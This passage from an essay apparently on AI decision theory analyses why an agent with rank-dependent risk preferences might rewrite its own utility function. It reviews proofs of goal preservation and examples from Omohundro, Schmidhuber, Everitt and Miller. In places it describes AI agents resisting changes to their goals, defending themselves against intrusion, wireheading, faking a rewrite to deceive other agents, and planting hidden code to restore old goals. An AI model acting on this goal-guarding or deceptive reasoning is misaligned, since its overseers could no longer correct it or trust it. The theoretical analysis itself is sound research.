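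These results help the self-rewriting agent only if some utility function fits every choice in its plan, which is guaranteed for a pessimist but not for an optimist. They also assume that the person's preferences stay the same as the experimenter adds questions, but expecting more choices can change the agent's best plan as well as reveal more of it.

### An offer that nobody planned for

Most agents will face some choices they didn't expect. Suppose the agent has rewritten itself in the $1M tree and the ball is white. Someone then unexpectedly raises the gamble's chance of paying $5M from 10/11, or about 91%, to 96%.

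An EU successor accepts if 0.96k is more than 1, that is, if k is above about 1.042. A successor with k = 1.09 accepts, and one with k = 1 refuses. The agent had no reason at 8.55 to prefer either.

The resolute copy can work out its own answer, provided it values the improved gamble as part of the whole decision tree. Accepting gives it a 10.56% chance of $5M, a 0.44% chance of nothing, and otherwise $1M. Its score for accepting is 0.9956² + 0.1056² = 1.002, against 1 for taking the $1M, so it accepts.

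The resolute copy would accept any improved gamble that gives more than about a 95.0% chance of $5M. The table compares it with four EU successors. The last column gives the most that each successor could lose on V, relative to the resolute copy, from one such improvement.

| k | Smallest chance of $5M that the successor accepts | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only a certain $5M, and then it is indifferent | 0.0121 |
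| 1.03 | 97.1% | 0.0050 |
| 1.052 | 95.0% | about 0 |
| 1.09 | 91.7% | 0.0079 |

The successor with k = 1 would turn down even a 99.9% chance of $5M to keep its sure $1M, and so lose about 0.012. The successor with k = 1.09 errs the other way, accepting gambles that the resolute copy would refuse. The losses are small because the choice arises only after a white ball, but the largest is more than the 0.0099 that the agent rewrote itself to save.

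### Planning for the unplanned

The agent could try to settle k by assigning probabilities to offers like this one before it rewrites itself. If at 8.55 it assigns a 50% chance to the improvement after a white ball, a plan to accept scores about 0.998 and a plan to refuse scores 1. Accepting is the better plan only if the improvement is at least 79% likely.

The agent is so reluctant because r(p) = p² gives small chances disproportionately little weight. If the offer is half as likely, accepting it adds half as much risk of ending up with nothing, and the resulting loss in V also falls by about half, but the gain from the chance of $5M falls to a quarter. The resolute copy accepted because it valued the tree as if the improvement had been certain from the start.

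So k = 1, which looked careless, is close to what the agent would choose if it thought it unlikely to get any unplanned offer. The effect of such offers on V is then almost linear, and the local utility function at the best plan gives nearly the right answer for all of them. In the $1M tree, this puts k just above 1. A noticeably higher k is justified only if the agent expects some chance of $5M whatever it does. For example, if it has a 5% chance of receiving $5M and otherwise faces the $1M tree, taking the money is still the best plan, but the local utility function puts k at 1.05, so the successor accepts the 96% gamble.

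Fallenstein assumes that an agent can never rule out facing a given choice. If the agent therefore gives some probability to every possible choice, a pessimist's best plan leaves little or no freedom in k. But an agent can't list every possible choice, and the successor's choices in the cases the agent left out depend on whichever function it happened to adopt.

### Simplicity and closeness

The agent might instead choose the simplest function that works. In the $1M tree this arguably favours k = 1, because the successor then only has to check whether an outcome is at least $1M. With more outcomes, a simple formula has the advantage of also covering amounts the agent never considered. For example, a successor with the exponential function u*(x) = 1 − e^(−αx), with x in millions of dollars, carries out the best plan if α is 2.4 or more. At α = 2.4, $2M is worth about 1.09 times as much as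 $1M, but this ratio depends on the formula chosen, because nothing in the tree involves $2M.

Another idea is to stay as close as possible to the agent's original preferences. The agent's own u has k = 2, so the closest value that works is just under 1.1, at the opposite end of the range from k = 1. But closeness can be measured in other ways. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, an online post, looks for the consistent preferences nearest to a set of inconsistent ones. For sure outcomes, it counts how many rankings have to be added or removed. The answer isn't always unique. Omohundro's traveller has preferences among three cities that run in a circle, and reversing any one of the three preferences is an equally small change that makes them consistent.

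The rank-dependent agent's preferences among sure outcomes are already consistent, so this method would not change them and would not help determine k. The agent's preferences violate independence only when it compares lotteries. The post's author tries two representations for lotteries and finds neither satisfactory. One can't represent common inconsistencies in human preferences. The other can, but the author couldn't find a method for resolving them.

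### Limited memory and foresight

Armstrong thinks an agent with limited memory and foresight might either choose approximately among complete plans or compress its record of past decisions into a utility function. He argues in *Closest stable alternative preferences* that which of these it does depends on what he calls "meta-preferences" and isn't directly determined by its preferences.

In the $1M tree, agents with the same V can produce successors that make opposite choices, depending on which of these procedures they use. An agent that compares complete plans at 8.55 chooses to take the money, so it needs k below 1.1. An agent that decides as it goes gambles at 9.05, and if it then compresses its record, it needs k above 1.1. If the agent at 8.55 could foresee all this, it would choose the first procedure, which leads to a score of 1 instead of 0.9901. But an agent with too little foresight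 to compare the plans may not be able to compare the procedures either.

The agent may also be unable to summarize its record of choices with a utility function. Suppose it has faced each of the Allais pairs on its own and made the usual choices. Each choice was the best one at the time, but no utility function over the three amounts fits both. The agent could drop one choice from the record or describe the outcomes in more detail.

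The agent could avoid settling k by giving its successor the whole range from 1 to 1.1. The successor would decide at once when every value in the range leads to the same choice, and would otherwise go back to V and the whole tree. It would accept the 96% gamble, as the resolute copy does. But it would have to remember what an orange ball would have paid, so it would lose some of the memory savings that made an EU successor attractive.

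### Utility over whole histories

Describing outcomes in more detail makes it much easier to find a utility function that fits. Suppose the successor keeps the agent's own u, with k = 2, but treats getting nothing after turning down a sure million in the $1M tree as a separate outcome with utility −10. In that tree it values the gamble at (10 × 2 − 10)/11, or about 0.91, which is less than the sure million's utility of 1, so it takes the million. In the $0 tree, getting nothing still has utility 0, so it gambles. This successor carries out the best plan for each tree taken alone, which no single k can do. But the size of the penalty is a new free number, since any penalty greater than 9 produces the same choices in these two trees. Different penalties can still lead to different choices elsewhere. With a penalty of 10 the successor accepts the 96% gamble, and with a penalty of 30 it refuses.

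Taken to its limit, this approach makes everything that ever happens part of the outcome. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, shows in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour then maximises some utility function. One such function gives the agent 1 unit of utility each time it takes the action that its policy prescribes for the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The policy gets the maximum at every step, and any other policy gets less. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A.

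The construction works because it treats every history as a different outcome. Independence constrains an agent only when the same outcomes appear in different lotteries, so that its choice in one case limits its choice in another. With distinct histories, this need never happen. Shah notes that when each action leads to a known history, the axioms require only that preferences among histories be consistent, and we can always arrange that by ranking the history the agent chose above the ones it didn't.

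If we allow functions like this, the question of which utility function the agent would adopt becomes trivial. Even the naive agent that pays a penny to move a switch and another to move it back is already an expected utility maximiser, for a function that rewards exactly those payments. It wouldn't need to rewrite itself to become one, and no observation could show that it had done so.

Such a function also doesn't help the agent build a successor, because the agent must find the best plan before it can write down which actions earn 1. The successor is in effect the resolute copy with its plan written as a utility function. In the tree with ten coin flips, that function needs an entry for each of the 1,024 branches, just as the list of instructions did.

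Shah expects an explicitly represented utility function to be fairly simple. A limit on the function's size would rule out most functions over histories while still allowing a few useful distinctions, such as a separate outcome for turning down a sure million. But he sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function depends only on the state of the world at a given time, so the agent may have good reasons to include some history. An optimist, for example, could have its successor gamble after two ball colours and take the sure outcome after the other three. Each added distinction makes more plans achievable and introduces another number that the expected choices have to determine.

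## Whether the rewrite keeps or changes the agent's goals

A rank-dependent agent that adopts a new utility function does something that AI theorists usually expect a rational agent to avoid. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and then acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion. That would be a disaster by the agent's original standards, so it protects its goals because, like everything else it does, this serves the goals it already has.

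*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program, called a Gödel machine, that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will bring more utility than continuing with its current code, including searching for a better rewrite. The utility function is part of the code, so the machine can change that too, but only if it proves that the change is better according to the old function.

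This rule does not require expected utility. Schmidhuber allows any utility function a programmer can state formally, including one that looks at the worst case instead of the average, so a Gödel machine could use V. In the $1M tree at 8.55, it could prove that a successor that takes the sure million scores 1 and its unchanged self scores 0.9901, and it would rewrite itself. If the proof took until 9.05 and the ball was white, the machine would gain nothing by rewriting itself, because by then the gamble scores 1.653.

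So an agent that judges every change by its present preferences may still change itself. Two proofs that it won't both rely on a further property of expected utility.

### The step that fails

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes an agent that chooses two things after each observation: an action, and the decision rule it will use next. It values a rule by the utility it has now plus a constant fraction of the value of what follows. The value of what follows is an average over the possible observations, weighted by their probabilities. Hibbard assumes that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its rule only for a strict improvement. He proves that it will then never change its rule, and so never its utility function:

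1. Suppose the agent could do strictly better by switching to another rule.
2. The values of switching and of not switching are both averages over the next observation. If switching has the higher average, the new rule must have a higher value after at least one observation.
3. After any observation, though, the existing rule already picks the action and the next rule with the highest value, so no other rule can beat it there. This contradicts step 2.

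Step 2 is false for the rank-dependent agent, because a successor can be better before the draw without being better after either ball. In the $1M tree, a successor that takes the money scores 1 before the draw, compared with 0.9901 for the unchanged agent. The two are equally good after an orange ball, but after a white ball the agent values the successor's choice at 1 and its own at 1.653.

An EU maximiser ranks the options in a later choice the same way now as it will when it makes the choice, so keeping its utility function serves its present aims. The rank-dependent agent prefers the money to the gamble before the draw, but prefers the gamble after a white ball is drawn, so changing its utility function would serve its present aims.

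Hibbard's proof requires only that a rule which is no better after any observation is no better overall, so it doesn't strictly need an average. Agents that evaluate a decision tree backward from the end, replacing each later lottery with its certainty equivalent, also meet this condition. The proof therefore works for them, although they make the Allais choices.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove a stronger result and show how much depends on the way the agent evaluates its future. They compare three agents, each of which can change its own utility function at any time:

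- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future by the utility function it will have then. Its best move is to adopt a function that gives everything the maximum score. A chess program of this kind that found a bug letting it type in a new utility function would do so, and would stop caring about chess.
- An "ignorant" agent scores futures by its present function, but predicts them as if it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to itself. All modifications look the same to it, so it may damage itself by accident.
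- A "realistic" agent scores futures by its present function and foresees how each modification will alter its behaviour.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications, meaning that any policy it switches to will still pick actions that are best by its original utility function. Unlike Hibbard, they let the agent break ties in any way. They assume that the agent's beliefs and utilities don't depend on the modification. The guarantee covers only the situations that the agent reaches.

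A naive agent is rather like the ignorant one, since it also expects its later choices to follow its present intentions. A sophisticated rank-dependent agent corresponds to the realistic one. It scores futures by its present V and correctly predicts what each successor will do, but it still rewrites itself.

The reason is again the averaging. In the proof, a successor that chose badly after one observation would have a lower average, and no gain elsewhere could make up for it. In the $1M tree, a choice that looks bad at 9.05, after a white ball, raises the agent's score at 8.55. The theorem is still partly reassuring, because the agent will make only changes that its present V approves. But the agent can now strictly prefer making such a change to making none.

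### Three things that "goal" can mean

An EU maximiser has no need to say precisely what its goals are, because it can keep everything the word might cover. For the rank-dependent agent, "goal" could mean:

- its ranking of sure outcomes, which puts $5M above $1M and $1M above nothing;
- V, its ranking of whole lotteries;
- its habit of applying V afresh at each choice, to whatever can still happen.

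The table shows which of these each successor keeps and its score in the $1M tree. As before, k is an EU successor's utility for $5M when $0 has utility 0 and $1M has utility 1.

| Successor | Ranking of sure outcomes | V | Habit of applying V afresh | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged self | kept | kept | kept | 0.9901 |
| Resolute copy that still values options as part of the whole tree | kept | kept | dropped | 1 |
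| Resolute copy that holds only a list of instructions | dropped | dropped | dropped | 1 |
| EU successor with k = 1.05 | kept | dropped | dropped | 1 |
| EU successor with k = 1 | $5M no longer better than $1M | dropped | dropped | 1 |
| EU successor with the agent's own u (k = 2) | kept | dropped | dropped | 0.9901 |

Every successor that scores 1 must have dropped the habit, because a successor that kept both V and the habit would make the same choices as the unchanged agent. If the habit is one of the agent's goals, any rewrite that gains anything changes its goals.

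The agent seems to have no reason to count the habit as a goal. V assigns values to lotteries over three amounts of money, and the habit affects those values only through the choices it leads to, which at 8.55 are worse than the alternative. Keeping V doesn't seem to be a goal either, since the agent is indifferent between a resolute copy that has V and a list of instructions that has no preferences. The agent protects only the lottery it will get. Omohundro's argument for keeping a utility function also treats keeping it as a means to outcomes with high utility. Most agents he has in mind have no better way to get the outcomes they prefer, but this agent does.

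An EU successor may have to give up the original agent's ranking of sure outcomes, even though that looks like the easiest thing to keep. In the $1M tree, the agent keeps this ranking and just chooses k = 1.05 instead of k = 1. But the mean-variance investor always prefers more money to less when both amounts are certain, because a certain amount has no variance. Its EU successor, with a target of about $149.5, is indifferent between $99 and $200 and considers both much worse than $149.5.

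The investor can partly repair this by making the successor's utility function flat above the target. The successor then doesn't object to $200 and still buys the best portfolio, but the investor can't make it prefer $200 to $149.5. As with the investor whose best payoff was capped, a successor that valued any dollars above the target would buy them and deviate from the plan. So any EU successor that carries out the plan must stop wanting more money at some point, although the investor never does.

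This is plainly a change of goals, and the investor accepts it because it makes things no worse by the investor's present valuation. The change would show only if something happened that the plan did not cover, such as an unexpected gift. A resolute copy that kept the investor's formula would still value such a gift.

### An agent that discounts the future unevenly

An agent's present ranking of its options can conflict with its later one because of how it discounts delayed rewards, as well as how it treats risk. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) considers an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broadly human abilities or better, that values a reward t days away at 1/(1 + t) of its full amount. On Monday it learns that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30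 is worth 30/3 = 10, so it prefers to wait. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16.

Economists usually assume instead that each day's delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor. An agent that discounts this way never changes its mind merely because time has passed. Hibbard's "constant fraction" is the same assumption, so his proof excludes Miller and Yampolskiy's AGI, just as his averaging excludes the rank-dependent agent. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that Paul Samuelson, who proposed the constant factor in 1937, called his own assumptions arbitrary. They expect that an AGI whose utility function emerged unpredictably would almost certainly have time-inconsistent preferences.

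Their solution is for the AGI to change its discounting to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the change. If it does this on Monday, then m = 1 on Tuesday, so the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10. These are the same values as on Monday, so it waits. At each later choice, the successor wants what the AGI, when it made the change, would have wanted it to choose.

The AGI's successor is very like the resolute copy that values options as part of the whole tree. Both keep the agent's valuation from the time of the rewrite instead of starting afresh. They still prefer the plan when the time comes, so neither has to force itself to follow it. The AGI's successor needs much less memory, though, because it has to know only the date of the change, while the rank-dependent agent's copy has to remember what it would have received on every branch it didn't take.

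Miller and Yampolskiy's AGI also differs from the rank-dependent agent in a deeper way, which they don't discuss. On any given day, their AGI satisfies independence. It maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of rewards, with one weight for each date, and only the weights change from one day to the next. Once it freezes Monday's weights, it is an EU maximiser with one utility function over sequences of rewards. For this agent, becoming a resolute copy and becoming an EU maximiser are the same rewrite. Its utility function comes from its Monday preferences, whatever choices it expects to face. The rank-dependent agent has to choose between the two rewrites because no single utility function agrees with V about all lotteries.

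Miller and Yampolskiy also ask whether the AGI might accept that its later self will see things differently. They think this is impossible by definition. If the AGI were content for its later self to make the trade-offs it now dislikes, it wouldn't really dislike them, and its utility function would be different. Their argument holds for an agent whose present preferences already cover everything it cares about, including any respect for its later wishes. It doesn't rule out such respect, and it implies that an agent with enough of it has no conflict to fix.

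An AGI might also solve the problem without changing its preferences. For example, it could make its later self less intelligent or less well informed, so that the later self would recognize its past self as the better judge and defer to it. Miller and Yampolskiy note that this works badly if the later self will face too many situations for the past self to give instructions about. Changing m avoids this difficulty, but two copies of the AGI could then disagree about how much time has passed, and therefore about what to do, because relativity makes clocks run at different rates depending on speed and gravity. An agent held only partly to its past self's wishes might even travel at high speed to change its clock's reading. The rank-dependent agent's copy needs an accurate record of the tree rather than a clock.

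### Gains that come from other agents

The best-known exceptions to goal preservation arise for other reasons. In a 2008 talk, Omohundro listed three circumstances in which an agent would want to change its utility function. The function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for storing a particular value in it. It might take up so much storage that deleting unused parts was worthwhile. Or the agent might want to add a taste for revenge and show it to an opponent to deter an attack. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives a more cooperative example of the third circumstance, in which an agent makes itself always want to honour contracts so that others will deal with it.

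Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, examine these cases. Suppose an agent would do better, by its old function U, if it behaved like an agent with a new function U′. They ask why it wouldn't keep U and just behave that way, and answer that sometimes the best behaviour includes changing U. In their example, a villain with a scanner that can read utility functions will shoot the agent unless it changes U.

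The rank-dependent agent can't both keep its way of choosing and behave like its successor, because at 9.05 it would gamble. Miller and colleagues say that an agent will probably gain from changing its function only if it cares how other agents will treat it and those agents can at least partly see the function. The $1M tree has no villain or scanner and meets neither condition, yet the agent still gains 0.0099.

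The two kinds of change also differ in whether the agent could gain by faking them. An agent that wants to reassure others would do better to deceive them, if it could, and keep its old function. Miller and colleagues therefore expect other agents to demand proof of the change, and the changed agent to search itself for hidden code that its past self might have planted to restore the old function. The rank-dependent agent would gain nothing by faking the rewrite, because the rewrite benefits it only by changing what it does at 9.05.

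### After the rewrite

An EU successor does not have the conflict that led the rank-dependent agent to rewrite itself, so the proofs of Hibbard and of Everitt, Filan and colleagues apply to it. If it can foresee the effects of changing itself, it has the usual reason to protect its new utility function. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot that resists being made to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro expects such systems to keep redundant copies of their data in several places and to defend themselves against intrusion and manipulation.

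The successor will resist changes to its utility function even if the original agent had no particular reason to choose that function. In the $1M tree, the original agent rates successors with k = 1 and k = 1.09 equally, but the two successors disagree about the gamble with a 96% chance of $5M. If they learned that someone might offer it, each would pay something to avoid being turned into the other.

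The successor also keeps its new utility function in cases where the original agent would have wanted a different one. Suppose the agent expects the $1M tree and builds a successor with k = 1.05. Before the draw, the organisers unexpectedly announce that an orange ball will pay nothing. The tree is now the $0 tree, and the original agent would want a successor that gambles, which requires k above 1.1. Someone offers to change the successor's k to 2 for free. The successor values taking the money at 0.11 and gambling at 0.10 × 1.05 = 0.105, so it declines the offer and takes the money if the ball is white. The resulting lottery has a V of 0.0121, while accepting the change would have led to one with a V of 0.02.

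A resolute copy that still had V could recalculate for the new decision tree and gamble. It would also resist having V replaced, because its later preferences agree with its present ones, but this resistance would lead to smaller losses when something unexpected happens. It would still evaluate its options from the date of its rewrite, so it would keep counting branches that an agent rewriting itself later would no longer count.

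The agent might try to avoid fixing the function too soon by giving its successor a provisional k, to be revised as the successor learned more. But Everitt, Filan and colleagues argue that if a realistic agent's utility function is going to change as it learns, the agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn, because it judges the future by the function it has now. A successor with a provisional k of 1.05 would therefore try to make that value permanent. The agent would do better to give its successor one fixed function over whole histories, in which the value of $5M depends on what the successor has found out. The agent would then have to decide in advance how each discovery should count, though a provisional k was attractive because of the discoveries it couldn't foresee.

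Other agents can still persuade or force the successor to change its goals. Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated one would rather have its goals altered than be destroyed. The successor will judge any such bargain by its own function, not by V. Miller and colleagues describe a series of these bargains. A machine that wants only paperclips allies with one that wants only thumbtacks, and to build trust both come to value the two equally. They then meet a stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and adopt its preferences to avoid a war. The original paperclip maximiser now wants paperclips destroyed, though each change was an improvement by the function it had at the time.

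Their remedy is for the machine, when it first changes itself, to add a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original function. The rank-dependent agent could do the same with V. Its EU successor would then have to store V and enough of the decision tree to apply it, so it would need nearly as much memory as a resolute copy.
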